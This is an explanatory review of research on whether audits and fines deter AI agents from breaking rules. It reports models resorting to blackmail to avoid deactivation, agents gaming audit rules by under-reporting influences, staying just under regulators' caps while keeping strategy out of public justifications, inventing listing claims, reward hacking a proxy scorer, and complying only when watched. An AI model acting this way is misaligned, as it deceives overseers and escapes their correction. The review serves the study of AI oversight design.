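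A more informative rerun would keep the instructions the same and remove only what the agent gains from the failure, for instance by making clear that deleting the test couldn't affect its score. If the failure then disappeared, the original was very likely a violation. If it continued, the agent might be unable to do the task, or it might have a habit that no longer depends on the reward.

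## Whether AI agents respond to audits as the theory assumes

The deterrence condition assumes that violations depend on gains and penalties, so audits probably won't stop a failure that continues after the agent has stopped gaining from it. An AI agent could meet this assumption in two ways. A deployed agent might read the terms of an audit policy and act on them, or developers might audit an agent during training, so that violations score badly and become rarer. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because a model might ignore penalties it reads about but still have habits shaped by penalties in training, or weigh stated fines carefully without ever having been audited in training.

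### Telling an agent how likely an audit is

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1 in a scenario where earlier researchers had found that models resort to blackmail when they face deactivation. The models' instructions stated an audit probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by between 18 and 49 percentage points, and the models took more account of the probability in their written reasoning.

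That is the direction the theory predicts. The study can't test the formula for the lowest audit rate that deters rule-breaking, because avoiding deactivation has no numerical value.

Mentioning audits may also signal to a model that it is being tested. To check this, the researchers told the models in a separate condition that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4 hardly changed, R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved as rarely as it did under a high audit probability. For Sonnet 4, the stated probability may therefore have reduced misbehaviour mainly by suggesting a test. This explanation fits Opus 4 badly, because the audit probability changed its behaviour but being told about the test hardly did. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising a test without being told.

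The researchers also varied who would suffer if the models misbehaved, telling them that the engineering team would lose their jobs or that other copies of the model would be deactivated. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behaviour didn't change consistently. In the deterrence condition, *F* is what the agent itself loses, so harm to others counts only as far as the agent gives weight to it. An overseer can't assume that a consequence will work as a penalty just because it is alarming.

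Observation seems to have very little effect on AI models when it carries no consequence. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models answered questions that came with hints, and some of them read a notice that their reasoning was under observation. Models mentioned the hints in 21.8% of answers with the notice and 20.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The theory would predict this result, because the notice attached no penalty to leaving the hints unmentioned.

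### Fines that read like prices

A stated penalty can also make compliance worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) deployed twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's Slack workspace and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery. Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

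Okamoto and colleagues found that ten of the twelve models complied every time when the instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine. When the instructions added that enforcement was by random audit, that a company was unlikely to be caught, and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in its Gemma 4. Five models stayed at 100%, and the other five fell by between 4 and 21 points. The two largest drops are too big to be noise with 25 trials per setting, but the smaller ones could be.

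When there is a fine, Gemini's behaviour fits the deterrence condition fairly well. If the fine only equals the saving, an agent that minimises cost should break the rule unless an audit is certain. When the researchers raised the fine to $7,200 and described an audit as likely, Gemini returned to full compliance. With a fine that size, the certified supplier is cheaper whenever the probability of an audit is above one third. The theory fits less well with the first result, in which the models complied even though there was no fine and the expected penalty was therefore zero.

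Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, who found that parents picked up their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine for it. Apparently the parents took the fine as the price of some extra time. For an AI agent, we can add a term *h* to the deterrence condition for whatever reluctance to break rules the agent already has:

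*pF*(1 − α − β) + *h* ≥ *g*.

In the running example, *g* is 1, so an agent with an *h* of 1.2 complies without any audits. If announcing a fine makes the agent treat the rule as a question of cost, so that *h* drops to 0.2, the overseer has to audit 10.1% of tasks to restore compliance. An overseer that announced an audit rate of 5% would have done better to state the rule without announcing a rate.

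How firmly the rule was worded also mattered. The neutral wording was only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
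| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

The small fine did not change Grok's compliance when the rule was worded as a command, but Grok almost stopped complying when the rule was a neutral statement with the same fine. An overseer that tested Grok only with commands would have thought that the small fine didn't affect its compliance.

News of actual enforcement raised compliance much more than stated odds did. When the instructions mentioned that a peer company had been fined, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This favours publishing audit results, at least for models that respond to enforcement. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant of the twelve models, hardly reacted.

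A deadline had the opposite effect, cutting every model's compliance to 9% or less under the neutral wording and the small fine. The theory predicts some fall in compliance, because the certified suppliers needed at least a week to deliver and urgency therefore raises the gain from breaking the rule. But the deadline also reduced compliance in models that had been almost indifferent to price. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

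The company would have paid these fines, and the agent knew about them only from its instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents weigh their employers' legal risks than of whether a penalty of their own would deter them. It also barely tests the attribution problem. Of 6,743 violations, 96% came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so an auditor who read it would rarely mistake the choice for an oversight. The agents had no reason to hide anything, because nobody penalised them for what they wrote. Some of the remaining 4% may have been honest errors, in which the model lost track of the rule.

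### When agents notice what they stand to lose

Some models barely respond to payoffs. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play games in which a player can earn more by betraying a cooperating partner. In six versions of one such game, GPT-4o cooperated 94% to 100% of the time when it moved first. The share of people who cooperated ranged from 18% to 43%, depending on the payoffs. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 did not change GPT-4o's behavior.

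GPT-4o dates from 2024, and this indifference doesn't seem to be general. Lu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models trained to reason at length before they answer, and these almost always chose the option with the highest payoff. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a similar divide among six newer models. In its bargaining game, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the values they claim to place on them, so exaggerating brings a larger share. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for exaggeration. A penalty of 250 outweighs any gain from lying, because there are only 100 tokens to win. The size of the penalty affected lying about twice as much as instructions that encouraged or forbade manipulation. All five reasoning models responded to the penalty, Claude the least. Llama, the only model that doesn't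 reason at length, barely responded.

The penalty in that game changed the agents' scores. Only telling agents about incentives seems to have less effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* tested a prompt saying that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success, and the prompt made no measurable difference to how many tasks two models completed. On some kinds of task, both models already succeeded every time, so they could not improve. Still, a promise that doesn't change what the agent can gain or lose isn't an incentive in the theory's sense, and agents may be right to ignore it.

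An agent may not notice even real incentives if it has to work them out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five recent Chinese models to answer questions and then rate how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. An auditor can check a rating by changing the part it refers to a few times and counting how often the answer changes. If the auditor mostly checks the parts a model rates as important, the model can avoid scrutiny by rating nothing as important.

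Honest ratings lose points under this rule because the checks are noisy. Suppose changing one fact flips the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. The measured share of flips has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.083. The score subtracts the squared gap between rating and measurement, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average whenever the auditor checks it. The auditor does not check ratings of zero, so they lose nothing.

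When the researchers listed the expected score next to each possible set of ratings, the models nearly always picked the set with the highest score. They hid the influences under this audit rule and reported them honestly under a rule that ignored the ratings. When the models had only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. So an overseer that wants its announced policy to deter violations should probably state the expected result, for example that a violation loses more than it gains on average, instead of leaving the agent to work it out from an audit rate and a penalty.

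Zhang and colleagues propose reserving part of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report. With 10% of the budget reserved, a simulated agent that always maximised its score reported about 98% of the influences honestly, up from 63%. The share that must be reserved depends on the noise. If every part of the question were like the fact in the example, a false rating of zero would lose 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 when checked. Honest ratings would then score higher than a set of zeros only if the auditor reserved more than a quarter of its checks.

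### Penalties under real ambiguity

Hardly any of these experiments include failures that could be honest mistakes. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its simulated online market, four models wrote product listings for competing sellers. The platform couldn't check whether a product was waterproof or organic. It received only complaints, some of them made by mistake by satisfied buyers. Complaints lowered a seller's reputation, which reduced its sales.

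Telling the models to be honest didn't help much. They still invented between 63% and 80% of what they added to the listings, depending on the model. Of six wordings of the instruction, only the one describing the reputation penalty made a large difference, and it worked on two of the four models.

Losing sales had almost no effect by itself. The sellers changed only when a fall in their score triggered a short note telling them to review their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. The note never mentioned honesty. When the sellers kept it in memory, the invented share fell by 17 to 62 percentage points. Without memory, they went back to inventing as soon as their reputation recovered. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. This makes sense because a deployed model has no training process to turn a loss into a change of habit. It has to work out that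 its own conduct led to the loss, and these models usually failed to do so without a prompt.

The platform also ignored complaints up to 7.5% of sales, while mistaken complaints ran at about 5%. Rubinstein's policy avoids this kind of fixed allowance because an agent can hide violations inside it. The allowance did protect honest sellers, who kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strict penalty with no allowance. When Yang and colleagues told the dishonest sellers to stay just inside the limit, the sellers couldn't judge where it was. They invented between 47% and 77% of their additions and lost their reputations. The four models are now old, and a more capable one might well have found the limit.

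Some newer models do settle close to a limit. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez let pairs of AI agents set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. In such markets, the agents' prices tend to drift above the competitive level without any agreement. A regulator logged the prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. A request for revision worked better on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above that level under all three and, judging by its notes, aimed to stay just under the regulator's cap. No single theory of deterrence would have predicted which kind of oversight would work best on which model.

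These agents were also less open than the purchasing assistants. Some left strategic reasoning out of their public justifications but recorded it in their private notes, and in other cases even the notes didn't reveal the strategy. A declaration in which the agent had to flag its own conduct in a fixed, yes-or-no style format was the most informative of the three sources, but Anto and Vazquez didn't find any of them reliable. An overseer would have to judge such agents mainly by their prices.

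### Audits during training

An agent can respond to an audit policy during training without understanding it. Wang and colleagues trained models of one to two billion parameters to score well with a small scoring model, and used two larger scoring models as their standard of true quality. The trained models learned whatever the small scorer rewarded. Before training, a Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 83% of tests. This rose to 97% after training with a scorer that rewarded confident detail. It fell to 17% with a scorer that rewarded answers that looked diligent, though that model also stopped answering most factual questions. This supports the definition of *g* as extra score, since the same model learned opposite habits from different scores.

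The researchers added audits to the first of these set-ups. An audit replaced the proxy score with the true one, and subtracted a fine if the proxy score exceeded the true one by more than a set tolerance. They tried several audit rates, adjusting the fine so that the rate times the fine was always 1. Under the deterrence condition, all of these rates should deter equally well. Two AI judges compared the final model's answers with those from before this training.

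| Audits during training | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won | Share of score gain without real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, at random | none | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the win rate by 3.9 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Rare audits with severe fines barely improved on no audits. Becker's proposal to replace frequent audits with larger fines therefore failed here, even though the expected fine stayed the same. Almost all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point. With three training runs per setting, it is hard to tell where the benefit levels off.

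The rare, severe fines halved the share of the score gain that did not reflect real quality, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers. That share is a weaker measure than the win rate because it relies on the same true scores that the audits fed into training. If that share is roughly right, the severe fines discouraged exploitation but also did some other damage that cancelled most of the benefit.

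Audits also give the model extra information about true quality, which could have improved the model without any deterrence. In the row with audits but no fine, the win rate rose by 1.4 points. The same number of audits with fines raised it by 4.3 points, so most of the effect at that audit rate seems to come from the fines. Wang and colleagues didn't run this comparison at an audit rate of 20%, where the model received four times as many true scores.

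### Why rare fines teach badly

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the variance of the training signal. Suppose an answer deserves a fine, and the fine is 1/*p* when an audit happens, so that it averages 1 at every audit rate. Its standard deviation is then

√((1 − *p*)/*p*),

which is 7 at an audit rate of 2%, 4.4 at 5% and 2 at 20%. Training has to estimate the average from examples. At 2% it needs about twelve times as many of them as at 20% to get an equally precise estimate.

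The training method makes this worse. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and training compared each answer's score with the average of the other seven. An audit rate of 2% covers about ten of these 512 answers. When one of them gets a huge fine, training pushes the model hard away from everything in that answer, including its good parts. The other seven answers to the same prompt then look better than they are, even if some deserved the same fine but weren't audited. The most negative weight on a single answer was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

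In the running example, auditing 12.7% of tasks with a penalty of 20 deters as well on average as auditing 25.3% with a penalty of 10, but the two policies aren't equivalent for a model in training. The penalty for a violation has a standard deviation of 4.4 under the first policy and 3.0 under the second, so training under the second needs about half as many violations to learn the same average. The second policy also requires twice as many audits, and the improvement may not justify them once audits are fairly common. Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt by their spread, which would limit the most extreme weights and could make the advantage of frequent audits smaller.

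### Random and targeted audits in training

The targeted audits in the table covered answers that the cheap scorer rated much higher than a second cheap scorer did. They produced the best win rate of any partial audit but used more audits than planned. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of answers, but the two scorers disagreed more often as the model changed, and the rate rose to 8.2%. Targeted audits were about as efficient as random audits at a 5% rate, raising the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits compared with 0.28. They were more efficient than random audits at a 20% rate, which added less than 0.1 points per thousand.

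Random audits, which have a fixed cost, also served as a comparison for the possible sign of evasion mentioned earlier, the small excess of answers just under the threshold for targeted audits. Measured against a smooth curve, that excess was 3.7% under targeted audits and 0.1% under random ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The model clearly didn't evade the audits on a large scale, since the audit rate went up. But it had fewer than two billion parameters and was trained for only 600 steps, and a larger model with more training might learn the threshold better.

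### When verdicts in training are unreliable

The audits in that experiment revealed what the researchers counted as the truth. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) instead derives how the share of bad answers changes during training when a checker sometimes rewards bad answers and sometimes rejects good ones. The speed and direction of learning depend on one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is the factor 1 − α − β from the deterrence condition. Bad answers die out if this factor is positive and take over if it is negative, and the model learns nothing if it is zero. A three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs behaved this way when Rad, Filom and colleagues added random errors to the checker's verdicts.

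In their analysis, any positive factor is enough, and noise only slows learning. The deterrence condition is stricter because an audit has to outweigh the gain *g* that the agent gets from a violation. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, a wrong program had no such advantage over a correct one, and when *g* is zero the two conditions are the same.

Their errors were also random, so the model couldn't learn which wrong programs would pass. But with an attribution test, training can favour the violations that look most like honest mistakes, which raises β. None of these training experiments measured how fast this happens with a realistic attribution test, which is probably the most useful thing for future experiments to measure.

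Training under audits can also teach a model to comply only when it expects an audit. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that training only on monitored tasks widened the gap between watched and unwatched compliance in models they had given certain traits. Models without those traits mostly showed no such effect. If every training task is visibly monitored, a model that complies only when watched earns the same score as one that always complies. A developer can avoid this by including tasks that look unmonitored and auditing a random share of them.
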